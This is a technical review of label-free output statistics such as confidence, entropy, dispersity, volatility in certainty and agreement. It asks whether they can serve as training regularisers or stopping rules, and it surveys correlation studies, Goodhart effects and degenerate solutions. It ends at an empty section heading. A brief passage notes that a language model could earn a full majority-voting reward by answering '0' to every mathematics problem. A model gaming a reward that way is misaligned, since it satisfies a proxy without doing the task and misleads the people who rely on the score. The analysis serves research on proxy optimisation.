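# Label-free output statistics as training regularisers and stopping rules, and the risks of optimising confidence

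## What label-free output statistics are and how they could enter training

A label-free output statistic is a number that summarises a model's outputs on a set of data without using the correct answers (labels). One example is the average probability that an image classifier gives to its top class. These statistics often rise and fall with accuracy, and they take very little computation. Engineers can use them to monitor a deployed model whose inputs arrive without labels, such as a vision system on a moving vehicle.

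Researchers have also proposed using these statistics in training, either as an extra term in the loss or as a signal for when to stop. They hope this will make models perform better on data unlike their training data. The risk is that training will improve the statistics while accuracy stays the same or falls.

### Logits, probabilities and confidence

A neural network classifier turns each input into a list of real-valued scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities p:

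pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Exponentiation makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to one. A language model does the same at every step of a text, with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that could follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

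Confidence is how much probability a model puts on its preferred output, whether or not that output is correct. The simplest measure is the maximum probability, max pⱼ. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when K classes share the probability equally, so low entropy means high confidence. Here are all three for two predictions over three classes:

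| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Maximum probability | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Margin | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.095 + 0.186 + 0.105 = 0.39 | 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347 = 1.08 |

The uncertain prediction's entropy is close to ln 3 (about 1.10), the maximum for three classes. If the true class is the second one, both predictions are wrong, but every number in the table stays the same.

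Confidence can also change without any change in accuracy. Dividing all the logits by a "temperature" below one sharpens the distribution. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The ranking of the words never changes, so a system that always outputs its top word would produce the same text.

### Losses, regularisers and early stopping

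Ordinary supervised training uses the labels. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for a single example is −ln of the predicted probability of the correct class. The confident prediction in the table has a loss of 0.11 if the first class is correct and 2.66 if the second is.

A regulariser is a further term that favours some property of the model besides fitting the labels:

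L = L_supervised + λR

R measures the property, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. In weight decay, a common regulariser, R grows with the size of the network's weights. No theory gives the right λ in advance. The McGill University course notes *Regularization* repeat the standard advice, which is to try several values and keep the one that does best on a validation set (labelled data held out of training). Choosing λ may therefore require labels even when computing R does not.

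Early stopping instead limits how long training runs. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes the usual method, which is to check the validation error after each pass through the training data and stop once it has failed to improve by some small amount for a set number of passes, called the "patience". Early stopping helps partly because networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before they memorise mislabelled ones.

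Even with labels, choosing a criterion is difficult. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. One ran training to its full length and then used the criterion to pick a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in training. The other also used the criterion to decide when to stop training. No criterion was best everywhere, and validation accuracy, often a good choice for picking from a complete run, could do noticeably worse when it also controlled stopping. When a criterion controls stopping, a temporary plateau can end the run before the best checkpoint is reached.

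### When the deployment data have no labels

All of this assumes that the validation data resemble the data the model will be used on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training data. For a classifier trained on photographs, they could be sketches, or photographs with blur or fog. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that accuracy on in-distribution test data is generally a poor indicator of accuracy on OOD data.

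The same problem affects checkpoint selection. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small network that brightens dark photographs was scored every 1,000 steps on 50 held-out training pairs and on the benchmark's test set. On one version of the benchmark, choosing by either set gave nearly equivalent checkpoints. On another, the checkpoint that scored best on the test set beat the one chosen on the held-out pairs by 0.92 decibels in one run and 2.03 in a second (decibels here measure closeness to a reference image). The best checkpoint on the test set came after only 2,000 of 20,000 steps. The test set's reference images were darker, which favoured an early model that still under-exposed its output.

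Labelled examples from the deployment setting would have exposed the mismatch, but they are often unavailable. Label-free statistics are a possible substitute, since anyone can compute them on the deployment inputs. But in the brightening experiment, the reference images had shifted and the dark input images had not shifted comparably, so a statistic that doesn't use the references could easily have missed the change too.

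If a model were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence on unlabelled data would equal its accuracy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being correct, so a calibrated model gets 80 per cent of its predictions right among those made with 80 per cent confidence. But many calibration methods struggle to keep this match when the data distribution changes, as Deng and colleagues point out, so average confidence is only a proxy for accuracy.

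### Four families of statistic

Confidence statistics average a per-input measure, such as maximum probability or entropy, over a dataset. A variant uses labelled source data to set a threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy on that data. It then computes the share of predictions above the same threshold on the new data.

Dispersity is how widely a model's predictions spread over the possible classes across a whole dataset. One measure is the entropy of the average prediction. A ten-class classifier that calls every image a truck with probability 0.99 has high confidence and almost no dispersity, and on a balanced dataset it is right about a tenth of the time. But dispersity can mislead when the classes are unbalanced, because low dispersity is correct if most of the images really are trucks. Some statistics combine confidence and dispersity. Information maximisation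 subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The nuclear norm sums the singular values of the matrix that has one row of probabilities per input, and it is large when individual predictions are confident and the predicted classes vary across inputs.

Volatility, meaning unevenness or instability, can be measured in several ways. Confidence can vary from input to input, predictions can flip from one training step to the next, or adding a little noise to the input can change the output. Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, measure variation across inputs. They sort the margins of all the inputs, which they call logit margins but compute from probabilities, and look for jumps between neighbouring values. They close by suggesting VC as a regulariser or an early-stopping criterion.

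Agreement statistics require more than one output for the same input. Two separately trained classifiers can label the same images, or a language model can answer the same question ten times; if seven of the ten answers are the same, the agreement is 0.7. Measuring agreement takes more computation than measuring confidence, and errors that the models or samples share raise the score.

### Measuring, choosing and optimising

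Measuring a finished model is the least risky use of a statistic, because a wrong estimate may mislead its readers but doesn't change the model.

Using the statistic to choose among checkpoints gives it some influence over which model is deployed. Researchers call a score used this way, without target labels, a validator. Deng and colleagues found that average entropy accounted for about 89 per cent of the variation in individual classifiers' accuracy across many altered versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. But when they used it to rank 65 different classifiers on one noisy version, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.02. Those models were trained separately, and checkpoints from a single run may be easier or harder to rank, but the gap is large enough that success at tracking one model's accuracy should not be taken as evidence of success at ranking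 models, or the reverse.

A statistic influences training most when it is optimised directly. It becomes part of the loss or the reward, and every update moves the weights in a direction that improves it. Training can then produce a model unlike any saved checkpoint.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of what happens as optimisation pressure grows. A generator produces three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed proxy ranks the rare third output highest, followed by the first and then the second. The proxy looks sound when used only for measurement, because nearly every output is one of the two common ones and it ranks those correctly. The problem appears when the proxy is used to select the highest-scoring output from several draws. Average true quality rises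 from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 for the best of four, then falls to 0.81 for the best of ten and 0.58 for the best of fifty, while the expected proxy score keeps rising. With fifty draws, the third output appears in 64 per cent of batches and is selected whenever it appears. Unlimited optimisation of the proxy would put all the probability on this output, giving the highest possible proxy score but a true quality of 0.4.

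This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it occurs both when developers train a language model against a learned reward and when they only select the best of n samples. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak form, in which the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero as optimisation increases, from a strong form, in which the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm. Which form occurs depends on how common very large proxy errors are compared with very large values of the goal.

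*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a limit on how far best-of-n selection can shift the distribution of outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, can be at most ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 2.0 for n = 20. Weight updates have no such built-in limit. But the paper also shows that the size of the shift alone does not determine which method is more dangerous. If the proxy equals the true goal plus a constant, no amount of optimisation does damage, but a small shift is enough to do damage when the proxy's flaw lies close to what the model already does.

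### Regularisers with opposite signs

Researchers disagree even on whether training should raise or lower confidence. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the entropy from the loss, which penalises confident outputs. They reason that a network that puts all its probability on one class for each training example has often overfitted. On CIFAR-10 the penalty cut test error from 7.04 to 6.77 per cent, but it did not help when they also trained on altered copies of the images. Reinforcement learning often rewards entropy too, to keep the system exploring.

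Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, add the entropy to the loss instead, so that confident outputs have a lower loss. They fine-tuned a small language model on worked solutions, computing the entropy term along those solutions. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49.1 per cent without the penalty to 58.2 per cent at λ = 8, the largest value they tried. On short programming tasks, it rose from 52.7 to 57.1 per cent at λ = 1 but fell back to 53.8 per cent at λ = 6. The best setting differed between tasks, and finding it required checked answers.

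They attribute the gain to problems with several correct answers, only one of which appears in the training data. Suppose answers 1 and 2 are right, answer 3 is wrong, and the training data show only answer 1. A model with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) never errs. A model that has memorised the demonstrated answer, with probabilities (5/8, 1/8, 1/4), errs a quarter of the time but has the lower cross-entropy, 0.47 against 0.69. It also has the higher entropy, 0.90 against 0.69, so an entropy penalty with λ above about 1.1 gives the model that never errs the lower total loss.

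A third model, with all its probability on the wrong answer, would have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. The labelled term excludes this model, because its cross-entropy on the demonstrated answer is infinite. Without that term, the objective gives it the same score as a model with all its probability on the right answer. We therefore need evidence on when a statistic that predicts accuracy in a model not tuned for it still predicts accuracy after training has optimised the statistic, or after someone has used it to choose a checkpoint.

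## Studies that measure the statistic without optimising it

Most of the evidence on label-free statistics comes from studies that do not optimise them. Researchers train a classifier as usual, compute a statistic on its outputs and check how closely the statistic follows accuracy. They need labels to measure accuracy, but not to compute the statistic.

### Volatility in certainty

Volatility in certainty (VC), which Hemmati and colleagues hope to use in training, takes four steps to compute on a set of N inputs:

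1. For each input, take the margin δ between the top two probabilities.
2. Sort the margins from lowest to highest, so that δ₁ ≤ δ₂ ≤ … ≤ δ_N.
3. For each pair of neighbours, compute vcₖ = [log(δₖ₊₁ / (δₖ + ε₀))]². The small constant ε₀, for example 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero.
4. Average vcₖ over the central 60 per cent of the sequence, from k = 0.2N to k = 0.8N.

Because step 3 uses ratios, a gap between two low margins counts for much more than an equal gap between two high ones. With natural logarithms, the gap from 0.05 to 0.10 contributes 0.48, while the gap from 0.50 to 0.55 contributes 0.009. VC also depends on the number of inputs, because more inputs pack the sorted margins closer together. For a smooth spread of margins, ten times as many inputs reduce VC roughly a hundredfold, so VC is comparable only between sets of the same size.

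Low VC means that the margins are close together, not that confidence is high. VC would be practically zero whether all the margins were 0.1 or all were 0.9. In ordinary networks, low VC and high confidence tend to occur together, because a good classifier gives most familiar images a similar, high margin. Hemmati and colleagues' training recipe may strengthen this link, because it includes label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below one. With their settings, this pulls margins towards 0.90.

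They tested VC on three networks. Two classified MNIST, small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the third classified CIFAR-10. To make the images harder to classify, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the network's loss on the true label. In one experiment, they built 25 test sets of 1,000 images and replaced up to 100 images in each with versions perturbed at ε = 0.10. In another, they perturbed all 10,000 test images at 16 values of ε from 0 to 0.030. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and log VC.

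| Network | Validation accuracy | Some images perturbed | All images perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.2% | −0.94 | −0.952 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.4% | −0.94 | −0.994 |
| VGG-style, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | −0.89 | −0.850 |

These correlations are strong, but FGSM is the only shift in the study, and it lowers confidence almost by construction. When the model classifies an image correctly, the top class is the correct one, so a small step that raises the loss lowers the top probability, and usually narrows the margin, before it changes the prediction. Almost any confidence statistic should therefore follow accuracy here. Fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar group of patients may instead leave a model confident and wrong. Hemmati and colleagues also report no comparison with the average margin or entropy on the same test sets, so it is unclear whether sorting the margins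 and taking log-ratios adds anything to these simpler statistics.

They also measured VC after each epoch (one pass through the training data) of training on clean images, using ten random validation sets of 1,000 images. The correlation between log VC and accuracy was −0.878 across epochs with accuracy above 0.5, and −0.132 across the rest. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy that log VC accounts for, which is about 77 per cent in the first case and under 2 per cent in the second.

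The later figure is encouraging for monitoring but is weaker evidence for a stopping rule. Accuracy and VC both drift during training, and two drifting series can correlate even if their turning points are unrelated. A stopping rule would need VC to reach its lowest value near the epoch with the best accuracy on the deployment data, which the correlation does not test. Hemmati and colleagues suggest VC regularisation and VC early stopping as future work but tested neither.

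### Average confidence and learned thresholds

Average confidence is the simplest estimator of accuracy, but it is reliable only if the model stays calibrated on the new data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average with a threshold set on labelled source data. Its method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), scores each input by the maximum probability or negative entropy of the model's output.

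Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 validation images right. The method sets the threshold just above the 100 lowest scores, to match the 100 errors. If 300 of 1,000 new images score below that threshold, the method estimates 70 per cent accuracy on the new data. The 100 low-scoring validation images need not be the ones the classifier got wrong, but for the estimate to be accurate, the number of images below the threshold must still match the number of errors after the shift.

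ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on MNIST, CIFAR, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and WILDS (datasets with shifts that arise in real use). The shifts included artificial corruptions, newly collected versions of old test sets and subpopulations missing from the training data.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every shift. Even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution, including its labels, and of the new input distribution, one cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without assuming something about how the shift arose. The assumption has to determine how labels depend on inputs in the new data. Estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

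They illustrate the argument with two overlapping bell curves, but it also works in a simpler case. Suppose a clinic uses a blood test with two readings, and half its patients are ill. Among healthy patients 90 per cent have a low reading, and among ill patients 60 per cent have a high one. A classifier that calls low readings healthy and high readings ill is right 75 per cent of the time. At a second clinic, 85 per cent of the readings are low. There are at least two explanations:

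- **Label shift.** The test behaves as before, but 90 per cent of the second clinic's patients are healthy. The classifier's accuracy there is 87 per cent.
- **Covariate shift.** Each reading means what it meant at the first clinic, where 69 per cent of patients with low readings were healthy and 86 per cent of those with high readings were ill. The accuracy is 72 per cent.

The unlabelled readings and the classifier's outputs are identical in both cases, so every label-free statistic takes the same value whether the accuracy is 87 or 72 per cent. A method can still do well on common shifts, but the theorem means that good results on one group of shifts do not guarantee good results on another.

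### Disagreement between training runs

Disagreement between two networks can be measured without a calibrated model, but it does not by itself determine their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often their predictions differed on unlabelled test images. If both networks have an error rate of e, their disagreement rate can range from zero, when they make identical errors, to 2e, when they never err on the same image.

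On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), disagreement was close to the error e itself. When two networks differed only in initial weights or training data order, the error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement. Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks of different width, depth or batch size. R², the share of variation explained by a straight-line fit, was generally above 0.85. It fell to around 0.7 when Jiang and colleagues looked only at networks trained with altered copies of the images, or only at those trained without them.

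Their explanation relies on calibration. If 70 per cent of a large number of training runs label an image "cat" and 30 per cent label it "dog", two runs picked at random disagree with probability 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42. If the ensemble of runs is calibrated, 70 per cent of the images with this split are cats and 30 per cent are dogs. A single random run is then right on these images with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and wrong with probability 0.42. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that if the ensemble is calibrated on some distribution, the expected disagreement between two runs equals the expected error of a single run on that distribution.

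Only experiments can show whether the ensemble stays calibrated after a shift. On PACS, which depicts the same seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the equality held approximately for pre-trained networks in all but three combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons, training on photographs and testing on sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that an ensemble's calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error matters most. Checking for this on a new dataset requires labels.

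### Nuclear norm

Average confidence gives no warning when a classifier assigns most of its inputs to a few classes. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, found that classifiers often do this on shifted data. They used ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. For each of four networks, a simple measure of dispersity had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across these test sets. (Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.)

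One study measured dispersity and confidence together using the nuclear norm, which other researchers had already maximised as a training objective. The study divided the norm by its largest possible value, so the score lies between 0 and 1. With ten classes, a model that is certain of every prediction and predicts each class equally often scores 1. A model that is certain every image is a truck scores 0.32, and a model that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 scores 0.10.

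They then took several fixed networks and measured how well each statistic followed a network's accuracy across 95 corrupted test sets. The table gives the average R² for each group of networks.

| Test images | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.990 |
| CUB-200 (bird species), corrupted | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.989 |

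Much of the gap in the last row comes from one bird classifier, whose R² was 0.30 with average confidence and 0.99 with the nuclear norm.

The nuclear norm's advantage depends on the classes being fairly balanced. In their 2025 comparison, Deng and colleagues removed images from some classes of ImageNet-C. The nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common, while average confidence still tracked accuracy. But the nuclear norm ranked different models well. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.94 across 65 classifiers on the noisy version of CIFAR-10, where average entropy could not rank them.

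Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, obtained a similar result with SoftmaxCorr, a statistic that is high when predictions are confident and fall into the classes in the proportions a separate vision-language model estimates. On the same noisy images, SoftmaxCorr reached 0.93, against 0.14 for the average margin. They also scored checkpoints from four networks every ten epochs, and SoftmaxCorr had a rank correlation above 0.93 with accuracy on a related set of images. This test is closer to checkpoint selection than a comparison of finished models is, but it shares a weakness with the VC result. Much of a correlation over a whole run can come from the early epochs, when accuracy is rising fast, but a developer usually has to choose among later checkpoints that differ much less.

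### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

Most of these experiments use artificial corruptions because they are easy to produce in quantity. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset it ranked models of different architectures, which is harder than ranking models with the same architecture. Here are some of the rank correlations for four of the methods. "Confidence change" starts from a model's accuracy on source data and subtracts the fall in its average confidence on the new data.

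| Dataset and shift | ATC | Confidence change | Nuclear norm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruption) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C (corruption) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, new data collection) | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.63 | −0.64 |
| CelebA (faces, unusual subgroup) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
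| CheXpert (chest X-rays, unusual subgroup) | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0.33 | −0.53 |

Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with only one on CheXpert and none on CelebA. A negative correlation is worse than no information, because anyone who trusts the score will tend to pick the weaker models.

Yu and colleagues attribute the subgroup failures to spurious correlations. In the CelebA training images, most blond people are women, so a model can learn to treat male faces as not blond and then misclassify blond men with high confidence. To check this explanation, they split PACS by object category, which creates subgroups without a strong spurious correlation, and the failures did not appear. So these methods fail when the model has learned a misleading cue and is confident because of it, not simply because a subgroup is small or unusual.

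The nuclear norm's 0.26 on ImageNet-V2 is far below the 0.94 it reached in Deng and colleagues' comparison on a dataset of the same name. One likely reason is that the models differed. Yu and colleagues used 109 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, while Deng and colleagues used a larger and more varied collection that included vision-language models. A rank correlation depends on the models being ranked as well as on the statistic, and models with a wide spread of accuracy are usually easier to rank than models that are nearly equal.

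The correlations also depend on how the models were trained. Yu and colleagues retrained their PACS models with four methods meant to improve performance on shifted data, none of which optimised the statistics. The correlation for one statistic based on the size of the output probabilities rose from 0.49 to 0.79 under one method, and the correlation for agreement fell from 0.91 to 0.85 under another.

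### Measures computed without the shifted data

A developer may lack even unlabelled deployment data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, asked whether measures computed on the original data can predict which models will generalise to shifted data. They trained many versions of three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as the learning rate and weight decay. Their measures included output entropy, calibration error and sharpness (how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly). They used these to predict the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on corrupted or perturbed ones.

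Measures that predicted the gap on clean test images did not reliably predict it on altered images. Calibration measures had an average correlation of 0.36 with the gap on corrupted images for one network but only 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two. Reliability also depended on how the candidate models differed. For one network that Nakai and colleagues examined closely, many measures ranked models with different learning rates little better than chance, but they did better when the models differed in weight decay.

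Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to pick one model from each of 26 groups. On a scale where 0 is the best model in the group and 1 the worst, the models picked by a sharpness measure averaged 0.13, those picked by validation accuracy on clean images 0.18, those picked by calibration error 0.21, and those picked at random 0.39. Validation loss did no better than random choice, at 0.44. The calibration measures here use source labels, so they are not label-free. A small gap also does not imply high accuracy, because a model that does badly on its training images can have a small gap too.

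Test prediction variance (TPV), the subject of Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, is a label-free measure of volatility. It is the average squared change in a model's outputs when its weights w move by a small random amount δ:

TPV = E‖f(x; w + δ) − f(x; w)‖²

Arpit found that TPV computed on training inputs nearly matched its value on test inputs from the same distribution, even for very narrow networks. Wider networks tended to have lower TPV and lower test loss. The match failed with only ten training examples, and also when he fine-tuned networks on noisier labels. With the noisier labels, TPV rose with width on the training inputs but fell on the test inputs.

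Arpit's analysis also shows that the expected squared error of the perturbed model is TPV plus the squared error of the unperturbed model. TPV can be computed without labels, but the unperturbed model's error cannot. A network can therefore be very stable and still be wrong. In the experiments, training and test TPV agreed just as closely when the gap between training and test loss was large as when it was small.

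### What a correlation can show

These studies can rule out a statistic that ranks ordinary models in the wrong order on data like those in deployment, because there is little reason to train on it. But a high correlation is much weaker evidence in a statistic's favour, because measuring and training vary different things. An R² of 0.99 across corrupted test sets is measured by changing the images while the weights stay fixed, whereas training changes the weights and keeps the images fixed. Model rankings compare different weights, but only weights that ordinary training produced.

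In ordinary models, confidence and accuracy often fall together because inputs far from the training data make a model both less confident and more often wrong. Training a model to be confident can raise its confidence without making it right more often. The evidence from models trained on unlabelled target data is limited. Tu and colleagues included models from nine domain-adaptation algorithms, which use such data during training, and SoftmaxCorr still had a rank correlation of 0.74 with their accuracy. But training on the target images is not the same as training a model to score well on SoftmaxCorr.

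Test-time adaptation by entropy minimisation does optimise the statistic. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that one such method, Tent, made a model overconfident on noisy CIFAR-10 images, tripling its calibration error. This overconfidence makes average confidence a less reliable estimate of accuracy. In *COME* (2024), accuracy under Tent rose briefly and then collapsed.

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran another entropy-based method five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. Final entropy ranged only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6 per cent, more than ten points below the best run. These results come from only five runs on one kind of blur.

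## Mathematical analysis of confidence as an objective

Mathematical analysis can resolve some of the questions that correlations leave open. One can work out from an objective's formula which models score best on it, and what must be true of the data and the starting model for training to reach a good model.

### Boundaries in sparse regions

The usual argument for rewarding confidence relies on the low-density assumption, which holds that class boundaries run through regions with few inputs. Suppose pictures of cats form one dense group and pictures of dogs another, with few pictures in between. A boundary through the gap misclassifies far fewer pictures than one through the middle of the cats, and unlabelled pictures show where the gap is.

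Entropy minimisation tends to move boundaries into such regions. With two classes, let z be the difference between the logits and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the probability of the first class. The slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore raises z where it is positive and lowers it where it is negative, which moves every prediction further towards the class it already favours. The push is zero when both classes are equally likely, strongest when the top probability is about 0.82, and almost zero near certainty. If a boundary cuts through the edge of a dense group, the push from the larger part of the group usually outweighs that from the smaller part, so the boundary moves out of the group.

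Suppose half the inputs lie at −2 on a line and half at +2, and z is the distance from the boundary. The average entropy is 0.365 with the boundary at 0, in the gap, and 0.392 with the boundary at +2, through the right-hand group.

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, built a training objective on this idea for data of which only some have labels. A classifier that models only the probability of a label given an input gains nothing from unlabelled inputs, because they leave its likelihood unchanged. Using them requires an assumption that links the position of inputs to their labels. Grandvalet and Bengio express it as a Bayesian prior, a weighting of the possible models, that is proportional to exp(−λH) and so favours low entropy. The most probable model then minimises

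L = Σ_labelled −ln p(correct class) + λ Σ_unlabelled H(p)

Grandvalet and Bengio's derivation relies on several conditions. First, among examples with the same input, whether an example is labelled must not depend on its class. If a clinic confirmed diagnoses more often for ill patients than for healthy ones with the same test reading, the labelled examples would overstate the risk of illness. Second, the classes must overlap little. Where they overlap, the right prediction is uncertain, but the entropy term pushes the model towards certainty. Finally, the model's output must vary smoothly. A very flexible model can be certain at every data point and change its prediction abruptly between them, so low entropy at the data points does not show that the boundary lies in a gap in the data. Grandvalet and Bengio added weight decay to prevent this.

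An experiment tested the overlap condition on artificial data from two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions. Averaged over 75 set-ups, the error was 14.9 per cent for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples, 14.1 per cent with the entropy term and 10.4 per cent when every example was labelled. Unlabelled examples helped most when the classes were well separated.

They then broke the low-density assumption by relabelling the data so that the true boundary ran through the middle of both groups. The entropy term did no harm, and the error was nearly the same as with labelled data alone, because they chose λ by cross-validation, which tests each value on labelled examples held out of training, and this set λ close to zero. Someone with no labels could not have used this check to detect the problem.

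### Spurious features under a shift

In Grandvalet and Bengio's set-up, labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, analyse a case where the two distributions differ. In the labelled source data, a spurious feature correlates with the label, as when most images of a given digit have the same colour. In the unlabelled target data, that feature is independent of the label. A classifier learns from the source data and then minimises entropy on the target data. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising entropy drives the weight on the spurious feature towards zero, even though no term in the objective penalises that weight.

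The analysis uses a linear classifier, which adds a signal part and a spurious part to get a score t and predicts a class from the sign of t. The loss is exp(−|t|) instead of the entropy, because it has a similar shape and is easier to analyse. In the target data, the spurious part acts as random noise around the signal part. If an input's signal part is 2, its loss is 0.135 without noise, and averages 0.209 if the spurious part adds or subtracts 1 equally often. Noise raises the loss here because the loss curve bends upwards, so training reduces the weight on the spurious features.

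The effect reverses near the boundary. When the signal part is 0, the loss is 1 without noise and 0.368 with it, so training increases the spurious weight. The proof's conditions ensure that the inputs that decrease this weight dominate.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| In the target data, the spurious feature is independent of the label and the signal | The feature no longer acts as noise, so the argument for shrinking its weight fails |
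| The signal separates the classes well | Many inputs lie near the boundary, where a larger spurious weight lowers the loss |
| Signal values spread smoothly within each group of inputs | Extremely confident inputs exert almost no pull, and a few uncertain ones can drive the spurious weight up |
| The starting classifier is fairly accurate on the target data and relies mainly on the signal | A classifier that ignores the signal can lower its loss by relying more on the spurious feature |
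| The overall size of the weights stays fixed | Scaling up every weight lowers the loss without changing a prediction |

The smoothness condition is still necessary when the starting loss is low. If the model's outputs are already certain and correct for most inputs, the average loss is small, but the few uncertain inputs still determine the direction of training.

Chen and colleagues tested whether entropy minimisation needs a good starting classifier, using a small multi-layer network on coloured MNIST digits. When colour matched the digit with probability 0.95 in the source data, entropy minimisation raised accuracy on the target data from 82 to 91 per cent. With a slightly higher probability of 0.97, the starting accuracy was only 72 per cent, and entropy minimisation lowered it to 67. The starting accuracy would have given some warning of this loss, but measuring it requires labelled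 target data.

The general theorem bounds the spurious weight but not the final accuracy. The paper proves convergence to the most accurate classifier only for a simpler case, with a single signal feature that is normally distributed within each class.

### Degenerate solutions

Without such conditions, a model can reach the best possible score while classifying badly, because entropy is zero whenever the model is certain, right or wrong. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign 100 images to ten classes, only one of which is correct, and a model that makes any of these assignments with full certainty has zero entropy.

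Some wrong solutions are also easy to reach. In the example with inputs at −2 and +2, moving the boundary to +6 lowers the average entropy to 0.047, compared with 0.365 at the correct boundary. The emptiest region lies outside the data, and a boundary there assigns every input to one class. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018), which adapts face recognition systems to unlabelled photographs, warns that minimising entropy alone will put most samples in the same class.

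Rewarding agreement between samples has a similar flaw. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) points out that a language model can earn a full majority-voting reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

Volatility in certainty (VC) is the average squared log-ratio between neighbouring sorted margins, so it is almost zero whenever every input has the same margin. A network that ignores its input and always gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.55 therefore has a near-perfect VC, about 10⁻¹⁰ if the formula's small constant ε₀ is 10⁻⁶. VC rises sharply only if this shared margin shrinks to around ε₀ or below, so it does exclude a network that is almost perfectly undecided.

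### A worked example for VC

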